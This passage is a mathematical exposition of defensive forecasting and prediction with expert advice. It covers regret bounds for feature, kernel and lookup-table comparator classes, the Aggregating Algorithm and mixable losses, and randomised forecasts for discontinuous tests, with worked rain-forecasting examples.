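|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | $2\sqrt T$ |
| $N$ given rules $f_1, \dots, f_N$ with values in $[0, 1]$ | $f_j(x) - \tfrac12$ for each $j$ | 1 | $\sqrt N/2$ | $(1 + \sqrt N)\sqrt T$ |
| One forecast for each of $N$ kinds of context | an indicator for each kind | $\sqrt N/2$ | 1 | $(1 + \sqrt N)\sqrt T$ |
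| Linear rules $\tfrac12 + \langle w, x\rangle$ | $x$ | $W$ | $B$ | $(1 + 2WB)\sqrt T$ |

The $N$ given rules can be anything the forecaster can compute, including neural networks, as Dwork and colleagues point out. The bound also covers every weighted average of them, because weights that are positive and add up to 1 have length at most 1. A forecaster who only wants to match the best single rule on the list can do much better with the method in the next section.

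The third row describes lookup tables. A rule with its own forecast for each month has $N = 12$, and a rule with its own forecast for each pattern of the last $k$ outcomes has $N = 2^k$. Only one indicator is 1 at a time, so $B$ stays at 1, but a rule with $N$ free entries can have a long weight vector.

### The price of a richer class

The linear rules of the previous section, with plain features $(x, p)$, have a regret bound of $2\sqrt{(1 + W^2)(1 + B^2)\,T}$, which is 0.04 per round after 10,000 rounds if $W = B = 1$. If $W^2 = B^2 = 10$, which allows ten context entries and ten weights all between −1 and 1, the bound stays above 0.25 per round until round 7,744 and is still 0.22 after 10,000 rounds. Always forecasting 0.5 loses exactly 0.25 per round, so a guarantee of losing at most 0.22 more per round than the best rule is close to useless.

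Irrelevant context entries also loosen the bound. Suppose the best rule uses only one of the ten entries, with weight 1. Then $W = 1$, but $B^2$ is still 10, and the bound after 10,000 rounds is 0.094 per round. If the forecaster had known to keep only that entry, the bound would have been 0.04.

For given rules and lookup tables, the price depends only on $N$:

| $N$ | Bound per round, $T$ = 10,000 | Bound per round, $T$ = 1,000,000 |
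|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.326 | 0.033 |

Over 10,000 rounds, the regret bound against a table with an entry for each pattern of the last three outcomes is 0.038 per round. A table for the last ten outcomes has 1,024 entries and a bound of 0.33, so a forecaster would need a much longer game to benefit from the extra memory.

### Comparators from a kernel's function space

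The functions in a kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which have an inner product and therefore a norm, can serve as comparators too. A function with a small norm also has small values, because $|f(x)| \le \sqrt{k(x, x)}\,\lVert f\rVert$ for every $f$ in the space. If $c$ is the largest value of $\sqrt{k(x, x)}$, the bound for plain features becomes

$$2\sqrt{(1 + \lVert q\rVert^2)(1 + c^2)\,T} .$$

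In the Fermi–Sobolev space, introduced earlier for smooth calibration, a function's squared norm is the square of its average plus the average of its squared slope. A rule that changes steeply with cloud cover therefore has a large norm.

Suppose cloud cover is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it rains exactly when the cover exceeds 0.5. The next table compares rules that are increasingly close to this pattern. A "ramp" forecasts 0 below the interval, 1 above it, and rises linearly in between.

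| Rule | Norm | Its average loss | Limit on forecaster's average loss, $T = 10^4$ | $T = 10^6$ | $T = 10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.284 | 0.253 | 0.250 |
| $q(x) = x$ | 1.12 | 0.083 | 0.129 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| Ramp from 0.45 to 0.55 | 3.20 | 0.008 | 0.111 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| Ramp from 0.495 to 0.505 | 10.01 | 0.001 | 0.308 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Jump at 0.5 | infinite | 0 | none | none | none |

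All the limits hold at once for the same forecasts, so the smallest number in each column is the real guarantee. After 10,000 rounds the wider ramp gives the best limit, and after 100 million the steep one does. The forecaster doesn't choose between them, because no norm appears in the algorithm. (The sharper bound for accurate comparators gives smaller limits and favours the steep ramp sooner.)

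Vovk notes that earlier methods, which need a limit on the norm in advance, can also cover all norms if one runs them with limits of 2, 4, 8 and so on and merges the forecasts. He credits the idea to Auer and colleagues.

No method can avoid regret that grows with the comparator's norm. For outcomes between −1 and 1, Vovk constructs an opponent who forces a regret of at least $2c\lVert q\rVert\sqrt T - c^2\lVert q\rVert^2$ against some rule of the chosen norm. With $c = \lVert q\rVert = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, this lower bound is 199 and his upper bound is 566. The two bounds agree to leading order when $c$ and the norm are large.

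The regret bound also grows with the number of entries in the context. Multiplying one Fermi–Sobolev kernel per entry gives a kernel for $m$ entries, with $c^2 = (4/3)^m$. The constant rule $q = 1$ has norm 1 in all of these spaces, so for a fixed number of rounds the bound against it depends only on $m$. After 10,000 rounds, that bound is 0.043 per round with one entry, 0.12 with ten and 0.50 with twenty.

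### All continuous rules, and rougher ones

The Fermi–Sobolev space doesn't contain every continuous rule, but it comes arbitrarily close to each of them. Kernels with this property are *universal*, and Vovk uses them to compete with all continuous rules. Let $q$ be a continuous rule and let $f$ be a function in the space that never differs from $q$ by more than $\delta$. If both have values between 0 and 1, their average Brier scores differ by at most $2\delta$, so the forecaster's average regret against $q$ is at most

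$$2\delta + 2\sqrt{\frac{(1 + \lVert f\rVert^2)(1 + c^2)}{T}} .$$

Choosing $f$ close to $q$ makes the first term as small as we like, and with $f$ fixed, the second term tends to zero as $T$ grows. In the limit, the average loss is therefore no worse than that of any continuous rule. This is an online counterpart of Charles Stone's 1977 result that a statistical method can learn any regression function from independent draws.

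The result gives no fixed rate, because $\lVert f\rVert$ may grow very quickly as $\delta$ shrinks. For example, a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a millionth of the cloud-cover scale is continuous but has norm 1,000. The regret bound against this ramp takes about 93 billion rounds to fall to 0.01 per round.

The comparators must be continuous. Vovk describes an opponent who controls the contexts as well as the outcomes. In a rain-forecasting version, the opponent starts with $x_1 = 0$ and, like Dawid's opponent, always picks the less likely outcome. After a dry day $t$, the next context is larger by $3^{-t}$, and after a wet day it is smaller by $3^{-t}$. Each step is bigger than all later steps combined, so the contexts converge to a point above the context of every dry day and below that of every wet day. The discontinuous rule "rain if and only if $x$ is above this point" has zero loss,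 while the forecaster loses at least 0.25 a round.

This opponent needs a very precise context, because by round 20 successive values of $x$ differ by less than a billionth. If the comparators depend only on the first $m$ binary digits of $x$, each is a lookup table with $2^m$ entries, and the regret bounds in the table above apply even if their forecasts jump. In *Competing with Markov prediction strategies*, Vovk proves a result for every $m$ at once. He uses the Weak Aggregating Algorithm instead of defensive forecasting. The algorithm averages the forecasts of an infinite list of rules, giving less weight to rules with higher past loss.

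Some continuous rules are too irregular to belong to any Hilbert space that gives a useful regret bound. Irregularity is commonly measured by the Hölder exponent $h$, where a small change $dx$ in the context changes the forecast by roughly $|dx|^h$. Smooth curves have $h = 1$. Paths of Brownian motion have $h = 1/2$, which is about the lowest exponent that Hilbert spaces can cover. Vovk's *Competing with wild prediction rules* covers rougher rules by using Banach spaces, which have a norm but no inner product. The average regret then shrinks like $T^{-1/p}$, where $p$ is at least 2 and is larger for rougher classes. For rules with $h = 1/4$ and a single context entry, the rate is close to $T^{-1/4}$. With $m$ entries, the exponent is divided by $m$.

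The constants are large too. For outcomes between −1 and 1, always forecasting 0 loses at most 1 a round. If $p = 4$ and the rule's norm and the space's constant $c$ are both 1, Vovk's sharpest bound drops below 1 per round only after about 11 million rounds.

### What a fixed rule can depend on

So far the comparators have used the context $x$, which can contain as much of the past as the forecaster likes. Vovk's *Leading strategies in competitive on-line prediction* considers *limited-memory* rules, which depend on the last $k$ contexts and outcomes for some $k$. A single defensive forecaster does as well in the long run as every continuous limited-memory rule, whatever $k$ is.

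*Competing with stationary prediction strategies*, another paper by Vovk, lets the comparators use the whole past but not the round number. Such a rule is called stationary, but the environment need not be stationary. A stationary rule can follow trends, respond to one-off events, use the time of day or the season, and do well in an environment that changes faster and faster. Vovk again uses the Weak Aggregating Algorithm, and the result is asymptotic, with no rate that covers every rule.

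### A pattern that changes halfway

A sequence with one sudden change shows how much the choice of comparator class matters. Suppose mornings alternate between overcast and clear for 10,000 rounds. In the first half, it rains after every overcast morning and never after a clear one. In the second half, the pattern reverses.

Over the whole game, it rains after half the mornings of each kind, so the best single rule based only on today's sky is to forecast 0.5 every day, for a total loss of 2,500. A forecaster who uses the past frequency of rain after similar mornings also loses about 2,500, nearly all of it while old data outweigh the new.

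Adding time to the context gives the class a better rule. If the forecaster divides the game into 12 equal periods and gives each combination of period and sky its own indicator, the class contains a rule with zero loss, because the change falls exactly between the sixth and seventh periods. With 11 periods, the change falls in the middle of the sixth, where no rule in the class can do better than 0.5.

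Letting comparators use past outcomes helps even more. The rule "forecast the outcome of two days ago" is the same in every round, but its forecasts adjust to the change within two days.

| Comparator | Features, besides $p$ | Comparator's total loss | Limit on forecaster's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single rule for today's sky | overcast, clear | 2,500 | 2,679 |
| One forecast per sky and period, 12 periods | 24 indicators | 0 | 104 |
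| The same with 11 periods | 22 indicators | 227 | 425 |
| Outcome of two days ago | that outcome | 3 | 22 |
| One rule for each half | overcast, clear | 0 | 64 |

The limits come from the bound for accurate comparators in the previous section, except for the last row, which follows from a guarantee on every interval. The running sum is short after every round and not only at the end of the game. Between rounds $s$ and $e$ it changes by $V_e - V_{s-1}$, so the regret over those rounds alone, against any comparator in the class, is at most

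$$2\lVert v\rVert\big(\lVert V_e\rVert + \lVert V_{s-1}\rVert\big) \le 4\,\lVert v\rVert M\sqrt T .$$

Using the same algorithm, the forecaster competes with the best rule for the first half and, separately, with the best rule for the second, without knowing when the change will happen.

If some rule is perfect within each of $K$ segments, the limit doesn't depend on $T$ at all. Let $L_k$ be the forecaster's total loss up to the end of segment $k$. Since $\lVert V\rVert$ is at most $M$ times the square root of the loss so far, the loss within the segment satisfies

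$$L_k - L_{k-1} \le 2\lVert v\rVert M\big(\sqrt{L_k} + \sqrt{L_{k-1}}\big) .$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{L_k} + \sqrt{L_{k-1}}$ gives $\sqrt{L_k} - \sqrt{L_{k-1}} \le 2\lVert v\rVert M$, and summing over the segments gives $L_K \le (2\lVert v\rVert M K)^2$. With indicators for the two kinds of morning and the feature $p$, both $\lVert v\rVert$ and $M$ are $\sqrt2$, so the bound is $16K^2$, or 64 for two segments.

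With the three-step search, the forecaster's actual loss is smaller still, 5.3 in total. It makes two wrong forecasts at the start and none for the rest of the first half, then loses 3.3 after the change before its forecasts are right again. Its regret against the best single rule is about −2,495.

The interval guarantee is weak on short intervals. In this example, the general bound is $8\sqrt T = 800$ for any interval, which is 0.16 per round over 5,000 rounds but exceeds the largest possible loss over 500 rounds. Methods designed for changing data achieve regret close to the square root of the interval's length, usually by starting new copies of a learner at many times and weighting them by recent results. Frequent changes also weaken the defensive forecaster's bound, because each new segment adds its own term.

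### When every comparator is poor

Low regret does not ensure low total loss if every rule in the class forecasts badly, and Perdomo and Recht concede that nobody can guarantee in advance that the baseline will fit the data. Even then, the forecaster gets more than a guarantee of doing about as well as a bad rule.

The regret proof drops the term $\sum_t (p_t - q_t)^2$. Keeping it gives

$$\sum_t (y_t - q_t)^2 = \sum_t (y_t - p_t)^2 + \sum_t (p_t - q_t)^2 - 2\langle v, V_T\rangle ,$$

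and the last term is small. A comparator's loss is therefore the forecaster's loss plus the squared distance between their forecasts, up to the usual bound. Vovk calls a forecaster with this property a *leading strategy*, since a comparator can match its loss only by imitating it. If the forecaster stays near 0.5 and a comparator always announces 0.9, the comparator loses about 0.16 more per round. Anyone can work this out before seeing a single outcome.

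Poor rules can also be useful when combined. Suppose two rules each lose 0.30 a round on average, and the squared difference between their forecasts averages 0.16. The average of the two rules then loses $0.30 - 0.16/4 = 0.26$ a round. If both rules are among the features, the class contains their average, so the forecaster competes with the average too.

A large loss doesn't prove that the class is poor, because if the outcomes are random, even the true probabilities can have a large expected loss. Vovk shows that if outcomes scatter randomly around the forecasts of some rule in the class, the defensive forecasts approach that rule's forecasts. For outcomes between −1 and 1, with the rule's norm and the constant $c$ both equal to 1, the typical distance between the two sets of forecasts after a million rounds is at most about 0.09, with 95 per cent probability. This is an instance of what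 Philip Dawid named Jeffreys's law, that two successful forecasters end up making similar forecasts. But a forecaster can't tell from regret alone whether a sequence is unpredictable or is predictable but the class is too poor to describe it.

In practice, a forecaster can include good rules in the comparator class from the start. For example, a forecaster who already receives the national weather service's forecast can make it one of the features, and the regret bound then also holds against the service. Going from ten given rules to eleven raises the bound after 10,000 rounds from 0.042 to 0.043 per round.

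The forecaster defines a class by choosing features and their scales. These determine which rules count as simple, and the regret bound is smaller against simpler rules. The forecaster doesn't have to believe that any rule in the class is true, and can add features later. A feature introduced in round $s$ is the same as one that was zero until then, so the running sum stays short and the interval guarantee covers the new comparators from round $s$ onwards, however they would have performed earlier.

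## Competing with a finite set of experts

The feature method's regret bound of $(1 + \sqrt N)\sqrt T$ against $N$ given rules also holds against their weighted averages. If the forecaster competes only with the best single rule, it can keep its total regret under the Brier score below $\tfrac12\ln N$ for any number of rounds. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 3.5, compared with 3,262 for the feature method.

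In this problem, the rules are called *experts*. In round $t$, expert $j$ announces a forecast $f_{j,t}$, and then the forecaster announces $p_t$. An expert can be a fixed function of the context, but it can also be a meteorologist who changes her mind about how to read clouds, or a commercial service that never explains its method.

### A sum of exponentials

Let $R_{j,t}$ be the forecaster's total loss after $t$ rounds minus that of expert $j$. Instead of the squared length of the running sum, the forecaster now controls

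$$Z_t = \sum_{j=1}^N e^{\eta R_{j,t}}, \qquad Z_0 = N,$$

where the *learning rate* $\eta > 0$ depends on the loss. If $Z_t$ never grows, every term in it stays below $N$, and taking logarithms gives $R_{j,T} \le (\ln N)/\eta$ for every expert.

Let $u_j$ be expert $j$'s share of $Z_{t-1}$, and write $f_j$ for its forecast today. If the forecaster announces $p$ and the outcome is $y$, the sum changes by the factor

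$$G(p, y) = \sum_j u_j\, e^{\eta[\ell(p, y) - \ell(f_j, y)]} .$$

The forecaster needs a $p$ for which $G(p, 0)$ and $G(p, 1)$ are both at most 1. Such a $p$ exists if the loss is continuous and satisfies, for all forecasts $p$ and $f$,

$$p\, e^{\eta[\ell(p, 1) - \ell(f, 1)]} + (1-p)\, e^{\eta[\ell(p, 0) - \ell(f, 0)]} \le 1 .$$

If $p$ were the true chance of rain, the left-hand side would be the expected exponential of one round's regret. Averaging over the experts gives $p\,G(p,1) + (1-p)\,G(p,0) \le 1$ for every $p$.

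The forecaster runs the three-step search on the error function $S_t(p) = G(p,1) - G(p,0)$. At a root the two factors are equal, and their weighted average is at most 1, so each factor is at most 1. If $S_t(1) \ge 0$, the forecast is 1. The bound on the weighted average then gives $G(1,1) \le 1$, and $G(1,0) \le G(1,1)$ because $S_t(1) \ge 0$. The argument for a forecast of 0 is the same.

*Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) uses a minimax theorem to prove that a suitable forecast exists. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009) replaces the minimax theorem with the intermediate value theorem, which gives an explicit search for the forecast. The version above is close to the one in Perdomo and Recht.

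### Checking the condition

For the Brier score, let $d = f - p$. The forecaster's loss minus the expert's is $2d(1-p) - d^2$ if it rains and $-2dp - d^2$ if it stays dry. Its expected value under $p$ is $-d^2$, and the two values are $2d$ apart. Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expected exponential of a quantity $X$ that takes two values:

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{X} \le \exp\!\big(\mathbb{E}X + \tfrac18(\text{gap between the values})^2\big) .$$

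With $X$ equal to $\eta$ times the difference in losses, the exponent is

$$-\eta d^2 + \tfrac12\eta^2d^2 = -\eta d^2\big(1 - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\big),$$

which is at most zero for $\eta \le 2$. Taking $\eta = 2$ gives a regret of at most $(\ln N)/2$. A larger $\eta$ fails, because at $p = 1/2$ with a small $d$ the expected exponential is about $1 + \eta d^2(\eta/2 - 1)$.

The $-d^2$ term is the properness gain, which the feature method's regret proof drops. Here it cancels the effect of the spread between the two outcomes, so the bound doesn't grow with $T$.

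For the log loss with $\eta = 1$, the two exponentials are $f/p$ and $(1-f)/(1-p)$. Their sum weighted by $p$ and $1-p$ is $f + (1 - f) = 1$, so the condition holds with equality and the regret is at most $\ln N$. The root of $S_t$ is the weighted average $\sum_j u_j f_j$. Each share $u_j$ is proportional to the product of the probabilities that expert $j$ gave to the outcomes so far, so the method is Bayes' rule with equal prior weights, as Chernov and Vovk point out.

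| Experts | Regret bound, Brier score | Regret bound, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.15 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 3.45 | 6.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.91 | 13.82 |

The experts can start with unequal shares. If expert $j$ starts with share $P_j$, the regret against it is at most $\frac1\eta\ln\frac1{P_j}$, so the list of experts can be infinite. For example, if $P_j = 1/(j(j+1))$, the regret against the thousandth expert under the Brier score is at most about 6.9.

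Under the log loss, an expert who announces 0 on a wet day or 1 on a dry day has an infinite loss, and its share drops to zero permanently. This adds little to the forecaster's loss. If one of ten experts with equal shares announces 0 and the others 0.5, the forecast is 0.45, and the forecaster's loss if it rains is 0.80 instead of 0.69. But if every expert who still has a share announces 0, so does the forecaster, and rain then gives all of them an infinite loss. The inequality still holds but is useless, because both sides are infinite. Adding an expert who always announces 0.5 prevents this. It raises the bound from $\ln N$ to $\ln(N+1)$ and keeps the forecaster's total loss to at most $T\ln 2 + \ln(N+1)$.

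### Two experts over five days

The opening section compared the scores of two rules on five days of rain forecasts. One always forecast 0.4, and the other used the cloud cover at dawn as its forecast. In the next table, these rules are the experts and the Brier score is the loss.

| Day | Constant | Cloud cover | Share of the cloud-cover expert | Forecast $p_t$ | Rain | Forecaster's loss | $Z_t$ after the round |
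|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0 | 0.095 | 1.994 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.560 | 0.643 | 1 | 0.127 | 1.962 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.719 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.160 | 1.962 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.719 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.042 | 1.939 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.776 | 0.695 | 1 | 0.093 | 1.928 |

On day 2, the shares are 0.440 for the constant and 0.560 for cloud cover. If it rains, the experts lose 0.36 and 0.01, and if it stays dry they lose 0.16 and 0.81. Therefore

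$$G(p, 1) = \big(0.440\,e^{-0.72} + 0.560\,e^{-0.02}\big)\,e^{2(1-p)^2} = 0.763\,e^{2(1-p)^2},$$

$$G(p, 0) = \big(0.440\,e^{-0.32} + 0.560\,e^{-1.62}\big)\,e^{2p^2} = 0.430\,e^{2p^2} .$$

Setting the two equal and taking logarithms cancels the $p^2$ terms, which leaves $p = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\ln(0.763/0.430) = 0.643$. Both factors are then 0.984, so $Z$ shrinks by 1.6 per cent whichever outcome occurs. The same formula works in every round, so bisection is unnecessary for the Brier score.

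The forecaster's total loss is 0.52, against 0.26 for the cloud-cover expert and 1.20 for the constant. The regret of 0.26 is within the bound of 0.35.

The weighted average of the two forecasts on day 2 is 0.680. Announcing it would have been a mistake, because a dry day would then have increased $Z$ ($G(0.680, 0) = 1.085$). Plain averaging works with a smaller learning rate, but Vovk notes, citing Kivinen and Warmuth, that the constant 2 in the bound then becomes 1/2. This raises the regret bound from $\tfrac12\ln N$ to $2\ln N$.

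### Skeptic's accounts

The same argument can be stated as a betting game. Skeptic starts with one unit of money, splits it equally among $N$ accounts, and uses account $j$ to bet that expert $j$ forecasts better than the forecaster, who sets the prices. Under the log loss, Skeptic uses an account holding $K$ to buy $K(f_j - p)/(p(1-p))$ tickets at price $p$. The account's money is multiplied by $f_j/p$ if it rains and by $(1-f_j)/(1-p)$ if it stays dry, and these factors are the exponentials above. After $t$ rounds, Skeptic's total capital is $Z_t/N$. The forecaster keeps that total at 1 or below, and each account started with $1/N$, so none can grow by more than a factor of $N$.

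Under the Brier score, the accounts lose money on average even if the forecasts are the true probabilities. Such a process is called a *supermartingale*. In the game-theoretic version, it is a function of the history whose expected next value, calculated with the announced forecast as the probability, never exceeds its present value. The 2005 theorem extends to supermartingales, so a forecaster can keep any of them from growing if it is continuous in the forecast.

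### The Aggregating Algorithm and mixable losses

Vovk had already obtained the same bounds in 1990 with a different method, the *Aggregating Algorithm*. It gives expert $j$ a share proportional to $e^{-\eta L_j}$, where $L_j$ is the expert's total loss so far. These are the same shares $u_j$ as before, because the forecaster's own loss multiplies every term of $Z$ by the same factor. The algorithm then computes a target loss for each outcome,

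$$g(y) = -\frac1\eta \ln \sum_j u_j\, e^{-\eta\,\ell(f_j, y)} ,$$

and announces any $p$ with $\ell(p, 0) \le g(0)$ and $\ell(p, 1) \le g(1)$. A loss is *$\eta$-mixable* if such a $p$ exists for every choice of experts and shares, and *mixable* if it is $\eta$-mixable for some $\eta > 0$. The Brier score is mixable for $\eta$ up to 2 and the log loss for $\eta$ up to 1.

Since $G(p, y) = e^{\eta[\ell(p, y) - g(y)]}$, the two methods allow the same forecasts. On day 2 of the example, both allow any forecast between 0.632 and 0.649. The three-step search picks 0.643, while the Aggregating Algorithm chooses by a rule that the user supplies. Under the log loss, both methods allow only one forecast.

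Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues (2010), in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*, worked out how far the agreement extends. If a continuous loss satisfies the exponential condition, the Aggregating Algorithm works with the same $\eta$. For yes-or-no events the converse also holds under mild conditions, once one relabels the decisions so that the loss is proper. With three or more outcomes the converse can fail. In their counterexample, the log loss applies to two of the outcomes, and every forecast loses 1 on the third. As the probability of the third outcome approaches 1, the best forecast for the other two still depends on the ratio of their probabilities, so no continuous proper version of the loss exists. They handle such games with a more complex algorithm that takes limits of forecasts.

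The absolute loss $|y - p|$ isn't mixable. If two experts with equal shares announce 0 and 1, both targets are $\frac1\eta\ln\frac{2}{1 + e^{-\eta}}$, which is below 1/2 for every $\eta > 0$. The forecaster's two possible losses are $p$ and $1 - p$, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more and exceeds its target. No constant regret bound is possible for a loss that isn't mixable. Chernov and Zhdanov (2010), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*, prove a bound of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$ for convex losses between 0 and 1. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds this is 152, compared with 1.15 under the Brier score. They note that for mixable losses the constant bound is tight for any fixed number of experts, so the Brier score's bound of $\tfrac12\ln N$ cannot be improved.

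The Aggregating Algorithm is usually more practical than defensive forecasting. Chernov and colleagues concede that with many outcomes, defensive forecasting requires finding a fixed point, which is generally hard to compute. Defensive forecasting has an advantage when the game changes in ways the Aggregating Algorithm wasn't built for.

### Experts who respond to the forecast

A *second-guessing* expert announces a function $f_j$ instead of a number, and its forecast is $f_j(p)$ if the forecaster announces $p$. Chernov and colleagues compare this with commercial banks that set their interest rates as a function of the central bank's base rate. Human forecasters tend to announce probabilities too close to 0 or 1, so Vovk suggests a second-guessing expert that moves each forecast back towards the middle.

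The defensive method hardly changes when each expert's forecast is a function $f_j(p)$ of the forecaster's own forecast $p$. The exponential condition holds for every pair $(p, f)$, including $(p, f_j(p))$, so the average of $G(p,1)$ and $G(p,0)$ with weights $p$ and $1-p$ is still at most 1. If each $f_j$ is continuous, so is $S_t$, and the same search and bound apply. With a single expert, the bound is $\ln 1 = 0$, and under the Brier score the search finds a point where $p = f(p)$.

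Suppose a list contains 100 continuous ways of adjusting a forecast, such as "move it a fifth of the way towards 0.5" or "add 0.03". The forecaster's total Brier score is then at most 2.3 worse than it would have been with any one of these adjustments applied to every forecast.

Small adjustments also give small correlations. Let $h(x, p)$ be a test function with values between −1 and 1 that is continuous in $p$, and add two experts who announce $p + \beta h$ and $p - \beta h$, cut off at 0 and 1. By the reverse argument in the section on the regret proof, one of them improves on the forecaster by at least $2\beta\,|\sum_t r_t h(x_t, p_t)| - \beta^2T$. This improvement can't exceed $\tfrac12\ln N$, and the best choice of $\beta$ gives

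$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\,h(x_t, p_t)\Big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,T\ln N} .$$

With 1,000 test functions and two experts for each, the bound is $1.95\sqrt T$, compared with up to $32\sqrt T$ for the feature method. The forecaster has to know $T$ to choose $\beta$.

Continuity is essential here too. An expert who announces 1 when $p < 0.5$ and 0 otherwise has zero loss against Dawid's opponent, so the forecaster's regret to this expert grows by at least 0.25 a round. If the expert's function instead falls steeply but continuously from 1 to 0 around $p = 0.5$, the forecaster can announce a point on the slope where the expert's forecast is no better than the forecaster's. Continuous advice isn't enough if the only forecasts allowed are 0 and 1, because a function that always announces the opposite of the forecast is then continuous.

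In 2007 Vovk wrote that it was unclear whether the Aggregating Algorithm could handle second-guessing experts. Chernov and colleagues later adapted it to do so. In the adapted algorithm, the forecast appears on both sides of the inequality that defines it, so they solve for it with a fixed-point theorem. The regret bound is the same as for defensive forecasting, so the advantage of defensive forecasting here is simplicity.

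### Experts with their own loss functions

Chernov and Vovk consider *expert evaluators*, who each bring a loss function $\ell_j$ and score both themselves and the forecaster with it. This is useful when nobody knows which loss suits the task, or when the experts are programs that minimise different losses. If every $\ell_j$ is proper and $\eta_j$-mixable, the forecaster uses

$$Z_t = \sum_j e^{\eta_j R_{j,t}} ,$$

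where $R_{j,t}$ is the regret to expert $j$ under that expert's loss. The exponential condition holds separately for each term, so it holds for the sum, and the regret to expert $j$ is at most $(\ln N)/\eta_j$. The bound is the same as when all the experts share one loss. An expert may even change its loss from round to round.

Properness makes this possible because it ensures that the condition holds for each loss with the same number $p$, read as a probability. Improper losses may satisfy the condition only after relabelling, and two of them may need different labels, so a single number could fail for one of them.

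To do well under several losses against the same experts, the forecaster lists each expert once per loss. With ten experts and both the Brier score and the log loss, the list has 20 entries. The regret bounds are 1.50 for the Brier score and 3.00 for the log loss, compared with 1.15 and 2.30 when the forecaster uses only one of the losses. With $M$ losses, each bound increases by $(\ln M)/\eta$, and Chernov and Vovk left open whether this dependence on $M$ can be improved. Infinite families of losses need other tools, which the next section covers.

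Experts may also *sleep*, giving no forecast in some rounds. A sleeping expert's term in $Z_t$ stays the same, and the bound then applies to the regret over the rounds in which the expert was awake. This gives a strong guarantee for changing data. For example, in a 10,000-day game with ten experts, the forecaster can make a copy of each expert for each day, 100,000 copies in all, and let each copy sleep until its day comes. Under the Brier score, the regret to any of the ten experts, from any day to any later day, is then at most $\tfrac12\ln 100{,}000 \approx 5.8$. This takes more computation, since all 100,000 copies are awake by the last day.

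Chernov and Zhdanov discount old losses by multiplying all past losses by a fixed factor in every round. With a factor of 0.99, a loss from 69 rounds ago counts about half as much as the current one. Their version of the Aggregating Algorithm has the same constant bound on discounted regret as the original has on ordinary regret.

### Averages of experts

The small bounds hold against each expert on the list, but not against averages of the experts. Suppose one expert always gives rain a probability of 1 and another always gives it 0, and wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one. Each expert loses 0.5 a round on average. The method announces 0.5 on wet days, when the two experts are level, and 0.83 on dry days, when the first expert is one point ahead. It loses 0.47 a round on average, slightly less than either expert, but the average of their forecasts, 0.5, would lose 0.25.

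The forecaster can add weighted averages of the experts' forecasts to the list. For ten experts, there are 92,378 averages whose weights are multiples of 0.1, and the regret bound against all of them is 5.7. But the number of averages soon becomes unmanageable with more experts or finer weights, whereas the feature method needs only $N + 1$ features.

Chernov and colleagues reported that, as of 2010, the known bounds favoured defensive forecasting for large function classes such as many Sobolev spaces, which contain fairly rough functions. The bounds for the Aggregating Algorithm were better for smaller classes, such as analytic functions.

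## Randomised forecasts and many losses at once

The methods so far need test functions that change continuously with the forecast, but decisions based on forecasts often change abruptly at a threshold. A hiker who packs a raincoat whenever the forecast probability of rain is at least 0.5 will pack it at 0.5 but not at 0.499. Checking whether the forecasts serve this hiker well requires a test function that jumps at 0.5, and the three-step search can then fail.

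### An error function without a root

Suppose the forecaster uses two features. One equals 1 for forecasts below 0.5 and is 0 otherwise, and the other equals 1 for forecasts of 0.5 or more. If the two running sums are 2 and −3, the error function is

$$S_t(p) = 2 \ \text{ for } p < 0.5, \qquad S_t(p) = -3 \ \text{ for } p \ge 0.5 .$$

Every forecast violates the defensive condition for one of the two outcomes, as with the gambler whose bets jumped at 0.5. For example, if it rains after a forecast of 0.49, the product is $(1 - 0.49) \times 2 = 1.02$.

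Dawid's opponent exploits this in every round by choosing rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Each forecast below 0.5 raises the first running sum by more than 0.5, and each other forecast lowers the second by at least 0.5. After $T$ rounds, at least one of the sums has absolute value at least $T/4$, whatever the forecasts are.

The same opponent can be used to prove that no deterministic forecaster can be strictly calibrated on every sequence, a classical result that David Oakes and Philip Dawid published in 1985. On the $n$ days with a particular forecast $v$, it either always rained or never rained, so the residuals all have the same sign and their sum is at least $n/2$ in absolute value. Summed over all forecast levels, the calibration error is therefore at least $T/2$, which is the error from forecasting 0.5 every day when it never rains.

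### Drawing one of two nearby forecasts

The opponent wins by knowing on which side of the jump the forecast lies. The forecaster can hide this by drawing the forecast at random from two points $q$ and $q'$ on either side, where $S_t(q)$ and $S_t(q')$ have opposite signs. It announces $q$ with probability

$$\tau = \frac{|S_t(q')|}{|S_t(q)| + |S_t(q')|}$$

and $q'$ otherwise. These weights make the expected value of $S_t$ zero, so $(1-\tau)S_t(q') = -\tau S_t(q)$. For either outcome $y$, the expected cross term is then

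$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - p)\,S_t(p)\big] = y \cdot 0 - \tau q\, S_t(q) - (1-\tau)\, q'\, S_t(q') = \tau\, S_t(q)\,(q' - q) .$$

The remaining expression does not depend on the outcome, and it shrinks as the two points get closer together. In the example, let $q = 0.499$ and $q' = 0.5$. The forecaster announces 0.499 with probability 3/5 and 0.5 with probability 2/5, and the expected cross term is 0.0012 whether or not it rains. With a fixed forecast, the opponent could have made the cross term at least 1.

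### The Any Kernel algorithm

Dwork and colleagues add this draw, taken from work by Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart, to K29\*. Their Any Kernel algorithm accepts every kernel, including those that are discontinuous in the forecast. Each round goes as follows.

1. Compute the K29\* error function $S_t^*$, which includes the pull towards 0.5.
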